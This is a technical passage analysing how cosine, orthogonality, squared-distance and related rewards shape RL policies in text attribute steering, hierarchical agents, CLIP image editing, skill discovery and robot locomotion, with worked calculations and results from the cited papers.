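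An unchanged text has a miscalibration of exactly 1. A value above 1 means the rewrite either moved backwards along the requested direction or went more than twice as far as requested. Orthogonality, like the cosine, is undefined for an unchanged text, but Chang and colleagues describe copying as a trivial way to minimise it, which implies that they score this case as 0.

None of these measures accounts for the text's meaning. An unrelated text with the right four scores would have a steering error of zero, so the researchers used a language model and manual review to filter out rewrites that no longer reflected their source.

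### How far untrained models miss

To test existing models, Chang and colleagues built a "steerability probe". They took 64 source texts from news, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, and wrote 32 requests for each. Every request specifies a change of 0.1 to 0.7, up or down, in three of the four attributes and no change in the fourth. The researchers sampled the source texts to cover the goal-space more evenly than ordinary text does, because combinations such as "more formal but shorter" would otherwise rarely appear.

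The prompt describes the size of each change in words, not numbers, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. A policy trained on squared distance would ideally respond to each wording with the average amount it stands for, such as 0.35 for an unmodified request if amounts between 0.2 and 0.5 are equally common. To avoid penalising models for vague wording, Chang and colleagues group amounts into the same ranges when reporting results.

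The models they tested came out in 2024 and early 2025. Llama3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the best of any model, which means an angle of 46 degrees if the movement was forwards. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, as median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama3.1-70B. Orthogonality improved much less with size, and telling the models not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

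Picking the best of several attempts helped, which shows that these models can produce better rewrites but rarely do. With Llama3.1-8B, the best of four attempts had a median steering error of 0.404, slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1. But each doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Reinforcement learning can make these rare outputs common, so that a single attempt is enough.

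### Training on squared distance

For training, Chang and colleagues reduced the problem to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in one while the other stayed the same. They trained Llama3.1-8B on 3,072 prompts from 384 source texts, with the negative squared distance as the reward.

For each prompt, the algorithm samples 64 rewrites and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. It doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so prompts with large errors count for more. It then updates the model on the eight best and eight worst rewrites. The second term in the loss pushes the change in the odds between a good and a bad rewrite to match their difference in reward. On its own, that term would be minimized by the exact solution for a beta of 1, which is far more conservative than the beta of 0.01 in the explicit KL penalty.

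They also trained models on miscalibration alone and on orthogonality alone. The table gives the average results on 1,024 prompts from 64 new source texts.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Full distance reward | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Miscalibration-only reward | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
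| Orthogonality-only reward | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Before training, the model's average miscalibration was almost the same as if it had returned every text unchanged, and it did return 13.2% of them unchanged. Training on the full distance cut the steering error by 60% and miscalibration by 70%. On average, one attempt by the trained model was closer to the target than the best of 128 attempts by the original. The remaining miscalibration of 0.294 includes both overshooting and undershooting, so it doesn't mean that the changes were 29% too small on average.

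Orthogonality worsened slightly, rising from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128.) Copying explains part of the low starting value. If the copied texts scored 0, the others averaged about 0.169 before training, so the share of sideways movement hardly changed among texts the model rewrote.

One possible explanation is that the gradient of squared distance is proportional to the error in each direction. If a rewrite is 0.3 short of the requested change and 0.05 off to the side, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.6 along the request and only 0.1 sideways. Training therefore pushes the policy much harder to make larger changes than to remove side effects, and a small side effect barely lowers the reward. Plain distance would correct the remaining side effects more strongly once the main error was gone, but Chang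 and colleagues did not test it.

The trained model learned to separate the two attributes in some cases. One test request was for a more formal text that was also easier to read. The original model used longer words and kept sentences at about 22 words, which made the text harder to read. The trained model also used longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which made the text easier to read overall.

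Chang and colleagues also tested requests that change both attributes, which the model had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 when both changes were in the same direction and 0.330 when they were in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign of more independent control. But the gap shrank mainly because orthogonality got worse for same-direction requests, while it improved by only 0.013 for opposite-direction requests. The original model's copying may again have made its scores misleadingly good, so the figures are weak evidence in either direction.

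### What happens when the reward covers only half of the error

The model trained on orthogonality alone reached 0.025 on that measure, by far the lowest in the table, but its steering error was higher than before training. This can happen because orthogonality is |sin θ|, which depends only on the direction the text moves and not on how far. It is also the same for opposite directions, since the sine is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. A model that makes a text much less formal when the user asks for slightly more formality gets a perfect score, as long as reading difficulty stays the same.

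The average miscalibration of 1.463 rules out two simple explanations of what this model learned. If it had learned to copy, the average would be 1. The average would also be 1 if it moved straight forwards or straight backwards at random, by no more than the requested amount, because the effects of the two directions on the average would cancel. So its changes must have gone backwards more often than forwards, or at least some of them must have been much too large.

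One reason to expect large changes is that a longer move in either direction makes the same side effect smaller relative to the whole change. Suppose any rewrite shifts the other attribute by about 0.05. If the requested attribute moves by 0.1, orthogonality is 0.45, but if it moves by 0.5, orthogonality is only 0.10. The Gaussian model did not create this pressure because it treated length and direction as independent.

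As a more general explanation for the results of both partial rewards, Chang and colleagues conjecture that large regions of equal reward leave the task underspecified and worsen overfitting. In their example, the miscalibration-only reward for a request about reading difficulty gives every level of formality the same score. This fits the rise in orthogonality to 0.366, since that reward does not discourage side effects.

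Their explanation of the orthogonality-only reward is compatible with the geometric one. Under its formula, changing a vector's length or flipping its sign doesn't change the reward.

The miscalibration-only model did worse on miscalibration than the model with the full reward, at 0.542 against 0.294, and the geometry doesn't explain why. Overfitting could, because the models were tested on new texts. The scale of the reward could too. Miscalibration divides the error by the length of the request, so the same error counts seven times as much on a request of 0.1 as on one of 0.7, and the balance between reward and KL penalty changes from prompt to prompt. Measuring miscalibration on the training texts would help to decide between these explanations, since a miscalibration-only model that had overfitted should do much better there than on new texts.

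## Cosine similarity: rewarding direction alone

Chang and colleagues' orthogonality-only reward gave the maximum score to a move directly away from the target. The cosine reward corrects this by scoring such a move −1. But like the orthogonality-only reward, it doesn't depend on how far the output moves, which affects both the training signal and the kinds of task it suits.

### A pull that is always sideways

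Let u be the vector of length 1 in the requested direction and θ the angle between u and the achieved change a. The reward is cos θ. To find its slope, imagine adding a small step to a. The part of the step that lies along a changes only the length, so it leaves the reward as it was. The part at right angles to a, of size δ, turns a by δ / ‖a‖ radians. Turning towards the target by a small angle raises the cosine by sin θ times that angle. The gradient is therefore at right angles to a, and its size is

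sin θ / ‖a‖

As a vector, the gradient is

(u − cos θ × v) / ‖a‖

where v is the vector of length 1 in the direction of a. The bracket is what remains of u after subtracting the part that lies along a. The inner-product reward t · a has the gradient t everywhere, so it pulls on length as well as direction. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) draws the same contrast for models that match search queries to documents.

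The slope of cosine similarity shrinks as the change gets longer. For a result 30 degrees off the target direction, the slope is 10 at a length of 0.05, 2 at 0.25 and 0.8 at 0.63. Under plain Euclidean distance, it is 1 everywhere.

The size of the gradient also depends on the angle between the output and the target, and is largest at 90 degrees. Beyond that, it shrinks as the direction gets worse, reaching zero when the output points exactly away from the target. A vector updated by gradient steps would be stuck there. *On the Dynamics Under the Unhinged Loss and Beyond* (2023) proposes an adjustment that treats such a vector as if it were slightly off the opposite direction, so that it can escape. A policy that samples many outputs is less likely to get stuck, since some samples will lie to one side and score slightly better.

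Very small changes have the reverse problem. With the earlier request of (0.6, −0.2), a rewrite that changes the scores by (0.01, 0) has a cosine of 0.95. Lowering its formality score by 0.02 changes the cosine to −0.95. The same reduction lowers the cosine of a rewrite that achieved (0.4, −0.4) by only 0.01. For tiny edits, the reward can therefore depend mostly on incidental word choices.

The value that the programmer assigns to the cosine when the text is unchanged affects what the policy learns. If that value is 0, copying the text scores higher than any rewrite more than 90 degrees off course and lower than any rewrite less than 90 degrees off. If the code instead divides by a small constant ε whenever the change is shorter than ε, the reward for those changes is (u · a) / ε, an inner-product reward that scales with length until the change is ε long.

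### Why gradient steps make vectors longer

Optimising cosine similarity can make vectors grow, even though the cosine doesn't reward length. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) proves that a gradient step on the cosine never shortens a vector. The step is at right angles to the vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new vector is longer than the old one unless the step is zero.

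If a vector has length 0.1 and is at right angles to its target, the gradient has size 10, so a learning rate (the multiplier on each gradient step) of 0.1 gives a step of length 1. After that step, the vector is about ten times as long as before and only 6 degrees off target. If the vector has length 1 instead, the same learning rate gives a step of length 0.1, which leaves the vector 84 degrees off target and only 0.5% longer.

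Large vectors thus learn slowly for two reasons. Their gradients are smaller, and a step of a given size turns them less. For two vectors of equal length ρ that are both moved towards each other with learning rate γ, the cosine rises in one step by less than

2γ sin²θ / ρ²

Doubling the length cuts this limit to a quarter. In simulations with random points in 20 dimensions, Draganov and colleagues found that large lengths slowed convergence about 100-fold and large angles about twofold.

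Their practical concern is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The network turns two altered copies of an image into vectors, called embeddings, and training raises the cosine between them. One such method, SimSiam, produced embeddings with an average length of 31.4 on small photographs in ten classes, and a simple classifier using them was right 48% of the time. With moderate weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the network's weights, the average length fell to 0.81 and accuracy rose to 73%. A penalty a hundred times stronger shrank the embeddings to zero and lowered accuracy to 10%, which is chance.

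Weight decay affects more than embedding length, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that length was the cause. A second experiment tested length more specifically by dividing all initial weights by 3, so that embeddings started out short. This raised accuracy in two methods that train on the cosine, from 39% to 44% and from 55% to 59%, but lowered it from 44% to 29% in DINO, whose loss doesn't use the cosine.

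Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues extend this work in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) and credit the growth result to a 2017 paper on face recognition. They also report an exception in SimSiam, where embeddings sometimes shrank even without weight decay. They attribute this to the network using one set of weights to produce every embedding, so it can't move each one independently as the proof assumes.

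Although cosine similarity does not depend on the length of an embedding, length still carried information after training. Networks gave longer embeddings to images that resembled their training data, and the classifier was more accurate on longer embeddings. Draganov and colleagues attribute this to the growth effect, because common kinds of image receive more gradient steps.

### Why policies can still make short moves

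The growth result is compatible with the Gaussian model, in which a policy trained on the cosine reward kept making changes of length 0.25. The result applies to free vectors, whose coordinates an optimiser can move directly and without penalty. It also depends on finite steps, because infinitely small steps at right angles to the vector would keep its length constant.

A policy's achieved change comes from running scorers on a text that the policy sampled. Training alters the probabilities of texts rather than the coordinates of any one text, so it can't lengthen a rewrite's change vector by taking a step at right angles to it. Penalties also discourage movement, such as the KL penalty for a language model or a torque penalty for a robot.

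Imprecision can instead push a policy towards longer changes, as it can under the orthogonality-only reward. Suppose a policy aims exactly in the requested direction, but each of two attributes varies around its aim with a standard deviation of 0.02. Calculations for this reference give an average cosine of 0.90 if the policy aims for a change of length 0.05, and 0.999 if it aims for 0.5. Aiming for a still longer change adds little once the intended change is several times larger than the variation.

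How much this matters depends on what the policy can adjust. The best policy in the Gaussian model improves its directions without changing its lengths. Some robot controllers can't do this, because they add exploration noise of a fixed size and training only moves the centre of the bell curve. To make its directions more consistent, such a controller has to move the centre further from no change. With sigma = 0.2, the best centre is 0.40 from no change at a beta of 0.08, and 0.57 at a beta of 0.02 (also calculated for this reference). These distances don't depend on the size of the request, so asking for a tenth as much in the same direction would give the same result.

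### Directions as subgoals

A reward that ignores the target's length has advantages in tasks where that length has no useful meaning. In Vezhnevets and colleagues' hierarchical agent, the manager and worker share a description of the game that the network learns from the screen. Its coordinates have no fixed units, and their scale can drift during training. An instruction to move by 3.7 would therefore mean different things at different points in training, but a direction does not change if all coordinates grow by the same factor.

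Every goal that the manager sets is a vector of length 1. The worker's reward at time s compares the goals from the last c steps with the changes in state since the manager set them:

R = average over i = 1, …, c of cos(xₛ − xₛ₋ᵢ, gₛ₋ᵢ)

Here x is the learned state, g is the goal and c is 10 in the experiments. The worker has to keep moving in the requested direction for several steps to score well on all ten terms.

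Vezhnevets and colleagues justify this choice on the grounds that a worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary location, and that directions carry over between situations. In the game Seaquest, for example, one goal made the player's submarine rise for air, which is useful from many starting points.

To test the choice, they trained a version whose goals were absolute locations, with a worker reward adjusted to match. It learned clearly less well, although they report only learning curves, not final scores. Because the experiment changed both the kind of goal and the reward formula, it can't show whether the gain came from expressing goals relative to the current state or from dropping their magnitude. Testing a version with relative goals and a distance reward would separate the two effects.

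The worker's reward also combined the cosine with the game's own score, and the score gave the worker a reason to travel far enough to achieve something. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the score from the worker's reward, the agent did better than the other reduced versions but worse than the full one. This is some evidence against rewarding direction alone, even in a system built around directional rewards.

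Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, supply something close to the missing comparison. Their agent, HIRO, also has two levels, and its upper level also asks for a change relative to the current state. But the lower level's reward is the negative Euclidean distance between the state it reaches and the state requested:

R = −‖x + g − x′‖

where x is the state before an action and x′ the state after it. After each action, HIRO subtracts the movement so far from the goal, so the goal stays at the same place while the robot approaches it. The coordinates are the positions and joint angles of a simulated four-legged "ant", which have fixed physical meanings.

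In one variant, Nachum and colleagues replaced only this distance with FeUdal Networks' cosine reward. The table shows results averaged over ten training runs. The Gather score is apples collected minus bombs hit, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Distance reward | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gather: collect apples and avoid bombs | 3.02 | 0.85 |
| Maze: walk round a U-shaped corridor | 0.99 | 0.16 |
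| Push: move a block out of the way | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Fall: push a block into a gap and cross it | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The gap is very large in the last three tasks. In Gather it is uncertain, since the standard errors are 1.49 and 1.17.

This is good evidence that the cosine was a poor replacement within HIRO, but weaker evidence that distance is better for hierarchical agents in general, because Nachum and colleagues designed the rest of HIRO around reaching states. For example, when HIRO reuses old experience, it replaces some past goals with new ones close to the change the ant actually made. These goals specify a distance as well as a direction, but the cosine reward uses only the direction.

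Stopping also matters in Maze, Push and Fall, because a run succeeds only if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last step. With a cosine reward, the upper level can't specify that the lower level should stop after 3 units, although it can issue a new direction later. The mixture of units may also have caused problems. Goals can specify up to 10 units of horizontal movement but much smaller changes in the joints, while over a few steps the legs may swing a lot and the body hardly move. The cosine would then be low even if the ant was walking the right way.

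HIRO's results for a fuller imitation of FeUdal Networks are harder to interpret. That version scored 0.01 in Gather and zero in the other tasks, but it changed the upper level's training and the state representation as well as the reward. A variant that changed only the representation did almost as badly (0.03 and three zeros), so the cosine reward may not have caused the failure. Nachum and colleagues also wrote their own version because the original code was not public, and they left out the original's special recurrent network.

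The two papers are compatible because their settings differ. Vezhnevets and colleagues worked with pixels and a learned state whose distances had no stable meaning. Nachum and colleagues worked with measured positions, on tasks that depended on where the robot ended up. Text attributes with fixed scorers, such as reading grade or word count, are closer to Nachum's setting, because a request for text two grades easier means the same thing throughout training.

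### Matching a change in an image to a change in words

Image editing is closer to the first case. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, maps images and texts to vectors in a shared embedding space. An editor can specify a change as the difference between two descriptions, such as "dog" and "cat", but there is no obvious rule for how far an image should move in that space when its description changes by a given amount.

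Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, use only the direction. They copy an image generator, freeze one copy and train the other. From the same random input, the frozen copy makes the "before" image and the trained copy makes the "after" image. The loss is

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

where ΔI is the embedding of the "after" image minus that of the "before" image, and ΔT is the embedding of the target description minus that of the source description.

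They compare this with a simpler loss that maximises the cosine between the new image and the target description, without subtracting a starting point. The simpler loss led the generator to add pixel patterns that raised CLIP's score without making the requested change. It also gives the generator no reason to keep its images varied, since the best solution may be one image repeated for every input. The directional loss penalises this because if every dog turns into the same cat, the changes from different dogs to that cat point in different directions, so they can't all match ΔT.

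Both losses use a cosine, so this advantage comes from measuring changes rather than from ignoring magnitude. The directional loss can still reduce variety, because it pushes every image to change in the same direction. *Improving Diversity in Zero Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations* (2023) addresses this by finding varied versions of the target description and matching the average and spread of the image directions to those of the text directions.

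The weakness at zero appears at the start of training, when the two generators are identical copies. ΔI is then zero, and the loss is undefined until their images differ. Once the images differ slightly, the gradient in the embedding space can be very large, which may help push the generator away from its starting point.

But the loss doesn't specify where to stop, and some changes remained incomplete. When Gal and colleagues turned a dog generator into a cat generator, it produced cats, dogs and animals in between. They fixed this with an extra network that steers random inputs towards the part of the generator's range that contains cats. A partial change from dog to cat can have the same direction as a complete one, so the loss's lack of a magnitude term is a plausible cause. But they didn't test this, and difficulty in changing the animal's shape could produce the same result.

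A newer method allows a comparison of several rewards. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*, edit an image while a generator gradually turns noise into a picture. At each stage they adjust the picture to raise an edit reward, and correct it if it drifts too far from the original. They describe three edit rewards based on CLIP:

- text-image: the cosine between the edited image and the target description
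- directional: the cosine between the change in the image and the change in the description
- contrastive: the cosine with the target description minus the cosine with the source description

They tested all three on a fixed subset of an editing benchmark. The similarities below appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how accurately the method preserved the parts of the image that should not change (higher is better).

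| Edit reward | Similarity to target text | Similarity to source text | Difference | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-image | 37.1 | 34.4 | 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Directional | 27.2 | 22.4 | 4.8 | 27.5 |
| Contrastive | 27.2 | 18.7 | 8.5 | 27.3 |

The text-image reward produced images that matched both descriptions well. Source and target descriptions usually share most of their content, such as a bird on a branch, so an image can score higher by showing the shared part more clearly. Subtracting the source removes much of this shortcut, and both of the other rewards subtract it in some form.

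The table doesn't show which reward makes the best edits. The text-image reward scores highest on similarity to the target and the contrastive reward scores highest on the difference, but these are the quantities they maximise. No column measures directional similarity. The directional reward preserved the image best on two measures, one of them perceptual similarity, but by small margins. Zhang and Chen chose the contrastive reward as their default. They acknowledge that using CLIP both to guide and to score the edits is circular, and they obtained a similar balance of editing and preservation with two other reward models in place of the contrastive reward.

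Their system avoids some weaknesses of the cosine gradient by rescaling every gradient to length 1 before taking a step. A long or nearly opposite change then gets as large a correction as any other. The step size, the number of steps and the limit on drift control how far the image moves. In one example, gradually loosening the limit turns a bunny into a pig, with plausible blends in between.

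## Policies that barely move, and rewards that put magnitude back

Zhang and Chen's image editor uses a step size and a limit on drift to control how far a picture moves. A cosine reward gives a policy no such control, because the reward is the same for moves of any length. The length therefore depends on other parts of training that vary with distance, and most of these favour short moves.

### Why the smallest correct step wins

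For the request (0.6, −0.2), a change of (0.006, −0.002) already has a cosine of 1, so no larger change can score higher. But larger changes usually incur a penalty elsewhere in the reward. Designers who want a rewrite to keep its source's meaning often add a reward for similarity to the source, which falls as the text changes. Rewards for robots penalize torque. The KL penalty is an exception, since it left lengths unchanged in the Gaussian model.

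A direct price on movement does more damage. Suppose the reward is

R = cos θ − k‖a‖²

with k = 0.5. Making the full requested change then costs 0.2, a fifth of the highest possible cosine reward. In the Gaussian model with sigma = 0.2, calculations for this reference give an average length of 0.20 at a beta of 0.08, 0.14 at 0.02 and 0.08 at 0.005, compared with 0.25 before training. As beta goes to zero, so does the length. Under squared distance with the same price, the average change would approach two thirds of the request.

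An experiment on code editing shows a price on change at work, although its reward contains no cosine. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, wanted language models to stop rewriting more code than a task requires. They trained a small model, Olmo3 7B, with GRPO and the reward

R = 1 / (1 + 0.33 D) × (0.2 b + 0.4 p₁ + 0.4 p₂)

D is the size of the edit relative to a human developer's edit, where size is roughly the number of characters changed times the number of lines changed. The build score b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. The other two scores are pass rates, p₁ on tests the old code passed and p₂ on tests it failed.

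Under this formula, code that the model returns unchanged earns about 0.60 if it still compiles and passes its old tests. A perfect edit the same size as the developer's earns 0.75. A perfect edit that changes one and a half times as many characters and lines as the developer's earns 0.57, less than the unchanged code.

The training mostly worked. On functions written by one of the other models, the average edit size fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a normalised scale. The share of edits that passed every test rose for four of the five models whose code it edited. But the trained model returned 19.94% of functions unchanged, and it often failed to apply a requested renaming throughout a function. Zhong and colleagues attribute both problems to the reward for small edits. Only 19% to 37% of the unchanged functions compiled, depending on which model had written them, so the model may have copied mainly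 when it couldn't do the task, as they suggest. Their reward gave 40% of its test score to the requested new behaviour, whereas a cosine reward has no comparable term to make a larger change worthwhile.

### Scorer noise sets a floor

Imprecision pushes the other way, as in the earlier example of a policy that varied around its aim. If a policy moves a distance L in exactly the requested direction, and the measured change has a random error with standard deviation n in each of d attributes, the errors add about d n² to the squared length. The expected cosine is then roughly

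L / √(L² + d n²)

This figure and those that follow were calculated for this reference. An expected cosine of 0.95 requires L to be about 3n√d. With n = 0.02, L must be about 0.09 for two attributes and 0.12 for four. The approximation slightly overestimates L when there are few attributes, and the exact figure for two is 0.07.

The formula does not include the target's length. Noise therefore leads the policy to move up to a minimum distance that depends on the scorers. For the request (0.6, −0.2), this minimum is between a tenth and a seventh of the distance to the target.

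With the movement penalty from above (k = 0.5), the best length for two attributes is 0.17 at n = 0.02 and 0.23 at n = 0.04, so replacing a noisy scorer with a more precise one would make this policy move less. The best length doesn't depend on the request. A length of 0.17 is about a quarter of the 0.63 requested here, but nearly three times a request of 0.06.

The movement needed to earn a high cosine can also fall during training. A fixed formula always gives the same text the same scores, so the only noise is the policy's uncertainty about how its wording will affect those scores. A policy that finds small edits with predictable effects, such as swapping one particular word, can reduce that uncertainty and earn a high cosine with less movement.

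### Agents that pose instead of walking

The clearest measured case of policies that barely move comes from unsupervised skill discovery, where an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without a task. The agent receives a random vector z and should act differently for each one. Many methods reward it when a second network can identify z from the agent's state. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that slight differences in state are enough to identify z and are easier to learn than large ones.

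In tests on a simulated four-legged "ant", most earlier methods learned to hold different postures on the spot unless the researchers specified which coordinates mattered. One of these methods, VISR, uses the inner product of two unit vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Another adds an exploration bonus to VISR, but this was not enough to produce large, consistent movements.

These results support the small-magnitude argument only by analogy. The agents learned their own description of the state during training, so they could describe a slightly bent knee as very different from a straight one. An agent can't do this with a fixed text scorer. VISR also compares z with a description of the state, not with a change in the state.

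Park and colleagues' repair starts from the squared distance between z and the agent's movement a, measured in the learned description:

−½‖z − a‖² = z · a − ½‖a‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term is constant for a given z. The rest is an inner product minus a penalty on length, which is why the distance reward stops increasing past a certain length. Park and colleagues drop the penalty and keep the inner product, so longer movements always earn more. To prevent the agent from earning reward by inflating its description, they require that the description never place two states further apart than they really are.

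The ant then learned to travel far in almost every direction, and it covered more ground than with any earlier method. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that the agent ignores the length of z and goes as far as it can. To reach a specific goal, they recalculate the direction at every step. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) adds that this objective treats all state dimensions equally, so the longest movements are not necessarily the useful ones. Later methods still build on this approach, and *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) credits them with leading results on tasks with camera images.

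### Director and the max-cosine reward

Director, an agent introduced by Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, uses a reward that combines cosine similarity with a check on vector length. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and represents each situation as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, a manager picks a goal in this vector space, and a worker earns reward for making the current state resemble it. The goal is a state to reach, so the reward compares two positions measured from the origin.

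Hafner and colleagues report that cosine similarity worked better than Euclidean distance, but they note that dividing the state by its own length encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where a small movement is enough to point at any goal.

The training method weakens this incentive. Each stretch of training has one fixed goal, and the worker estimates later rewards as if that goal will stay in place, so it gains nothing from being ready for the next one. However, it can still turn faster near the origin, and once it points the right way, moving outwards doesn't increase a plain cosine reward.

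Their alternative, max-cosine, divides both vectors by the longer of the two lengths:

R = (g / m) · (s / m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)

The reward is the cosine between the goal g and the new state s, multiplied by the shorter vector's length divided by the longer's. If s points in the same direction as g and is q times as long, the reward is q when q is below 1 and 1/q when q is above 1, so half the goal's length and double its length both score 0.5. When s has zero length, the reward can naturally be set to 0.

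Max-cosine penalizes errors along the goal direction more than sideways errors. The formula gives 0.90 to a state that is a tenth too short, 0.91 to one that is a tenth too long, and 0.99 to one that misses sideways by the same distance. Training on this reward would therefore push a policy strongly to get the length right but only weakly to remove small side effects.

Hafner and colleagues compared four worker rewards across several tasks:

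- max-cosine
- the plain inner product g · s
- the inner product divided by the squared length of the goal
- negative Euclidean distance

The three rewards based on inner products all did well, and distance did substantially worse. The paper's suggested explanation is that an inner product lets the manager mark a coordinate as irrelevant by setting it to zero, whereas under the distance reward the worker has to bring that coordinate to zero. This is plausible for 1,024 learned coordinates, many of which may not matter for a given goal. It applies only partly to max-cosine, because movement in an irrelevant coordinate lowers that reward once the state vector is longer than the goal vector. Sensitivity to the scale of the coordinates probably doesn't explain why distance did worse, since the plain inner product is also sensitive to scale and did well.

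Plain cosine was not among the four rewards compared, so the claim that it would keep workers near the origin rests on reasoning alone. To test it, one could train a worker on plain cosine and compare the lengths of its states with those under max-cosine. The comparison also gives little sign that matching the length mattered in these tasks, since both unlimited inner products performed well even though, as Hafner and colleagues note, they encourage overshooting. The manager may have learned to choose goals that were useful even when the worker overshot them.

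Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, compared max-cosine with negative Euclidean distance in a different two-level agent. The choice made little difference in two navigation tasks and a simple robot-arm task. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot has to run, max-cosine reached higher peaks, but its performance varied much more and sometimes collapsed to below chance. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per reward, but Schiewer and colleagues chose distance for their other experiments on simulated robots because of it.

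The maximum in the formula makes the reward's slope jump. Schiewer and colleagues suspect that it causes sudden jumps in the reward itself, but the reward is continuous because the two lengths are equal where m switches from one to the other. As a state that points at the goal grows past the goal's length, the slope changes from 1/‖g‖ to −1/‖g‖, and a similar reversal occurs at that length in other directions. Plain distance has such a kink only at the target. Schiewer and colleagues train their agents by passing gradients through the world model, so an abrupt change of slope could plausibly disturb training.

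They also found that the reward's sign affected behaviour. With negative rewards at every step, the worker could learn to end the episode early instead of pursuing its goal. With positive rewards, it avoided states that ended the episode, even when one of them was the goal. They solved this by hiding the environment's end-of-episode signal from the worker. A designer who switches between distance and cosine rewards may see changes in behaviour caused by the reward's sign rather than its geometry.

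### Direction and speed in robot rewards

A robot told to travel in a given direction can score well on cosine similarity while barely moving, so its designers usually reward speed as well. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's simulation software Isaac Lab, works through several ways to do this with a small wheeled robot. The robot's command is a vector of length 1, so it specifies a direction but not a speed.

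The first reward adds forward speed to alignment, which is the cosine between the robot's heading and the command. Even after an improvement to the robots' inputs, they only inched forward. A likely reason is that a stationary robot facing the right way already earns the full alignment reward. The tutorial compares a sum to a logical "or" and replaces it with a product, to act as an "and":

R = forward speed × alignment

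Training became faster, but the robots drove in reverse when the command pointed behind them, because their forward speed and alignment were then both negative and the product was positive.

For a robot that moves only along its own axis, this product equals the inner product of its velocity and the command. A reversing robot does travel in the commanded direction, so the reward measured movement correctly. The designer also wanted the robot to face forwards, but the command didn't include that. The tutorial says that reversing may be desirable.

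The tutorial's fix replaces alignment with its exponential, which is always positive. The robots then turned to face the commanded direction before driving. They can still earn some reward for driving the wrong way. At the same forward speed, a robot moving at right angles to the command earns 37% of the full reward, and one moving directly away earns 14%.

Text rewards can contain a more harmful version of the double negative. Suppose a designer multiplies the cosine by the fraction of the request achieved, (t · a) / ‖t‖². The exact opposite of the request scores −1 on both factors, so their product is 1, the same reward the target earns. Multiplying the cosine by the length of the change avoids this problem, since a length can't be negative.

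*Agile But Safe* (2024) gives its robot a reward equal to its forward speed divided by 4.5 metres per second, a speed it can't reach. Negative forward speed counts as zero, so the robot earns nothing for reversing. It earns the reward only while its heading is within 105 degrees of the direction to the goal. Since that limit is more than a right angle, the robot can earn reward while moving slightly away from the goal, which may help it get round obstacles.

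A cap on useful speed is another option. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), the command to a four-legged robot also gives only a direction, because the feasible speed on rough ground is often unclear. For example, the robot can walk faster downhill than uphill. If v is the part of its velocity in the commanded direction, in metres per second, the reward is

exp(−2(v − 0.6)²) for v below 0.6, and 1 for v of 0.6 or more

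This term uses an inner product and stops increasing once that product reaches 0.6, the top speed of an earlier controller on flat ground. A separate term penalises sideways velocity. Standing still earns 0.49 on the first term and the maximum on the second, so a policy can get much of the reward without walking. The policy learned to walk anyway, presumably because the remaining gain outweighed the small penalty on torque.

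In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues reward the true cosine similarity between a robot's velocity and the direction to its target, but only early in training. The main reward depends on how close the robot is to the target in the last second of a six-second episode. Once that reward reaches half its maximum, they remove the cosine term. After that, the robot can't earn reward just by creeping in the right direction, because only its final position and the penalties for moving count.

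Rudin and colleagues also penalise a robot that moves at less than 0.1 metres per second while it is more than half a metre from its target. They explain that training discounts later costs, so the policy learned to postpone the effort of walking and then run to the target at the last moment. The need for this penalty is therefore not clear evidence that a cosine reward leads to small-magnitude solutions.

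Explicit penalties for standing still remain common in reward functions for robots that navigate to a goal. *SEA-Nav* (2026) multiplies forward speed by the cosine of the heading error and penalises a robot that has barely moved over a recent period. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) gives a weight of 6 to velocity towards the goal and 3 to the cosine between the robot's forward axis and its velocity. The cosine term gives the same reward at any speed, so a robot that moves slowly straight forward still gains about 2.5 points per step after a time penalty of 0.5. A penalty of 50 applies below set speeds, but the robot can avoid it by staying just above them.

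### What each repair leaves open

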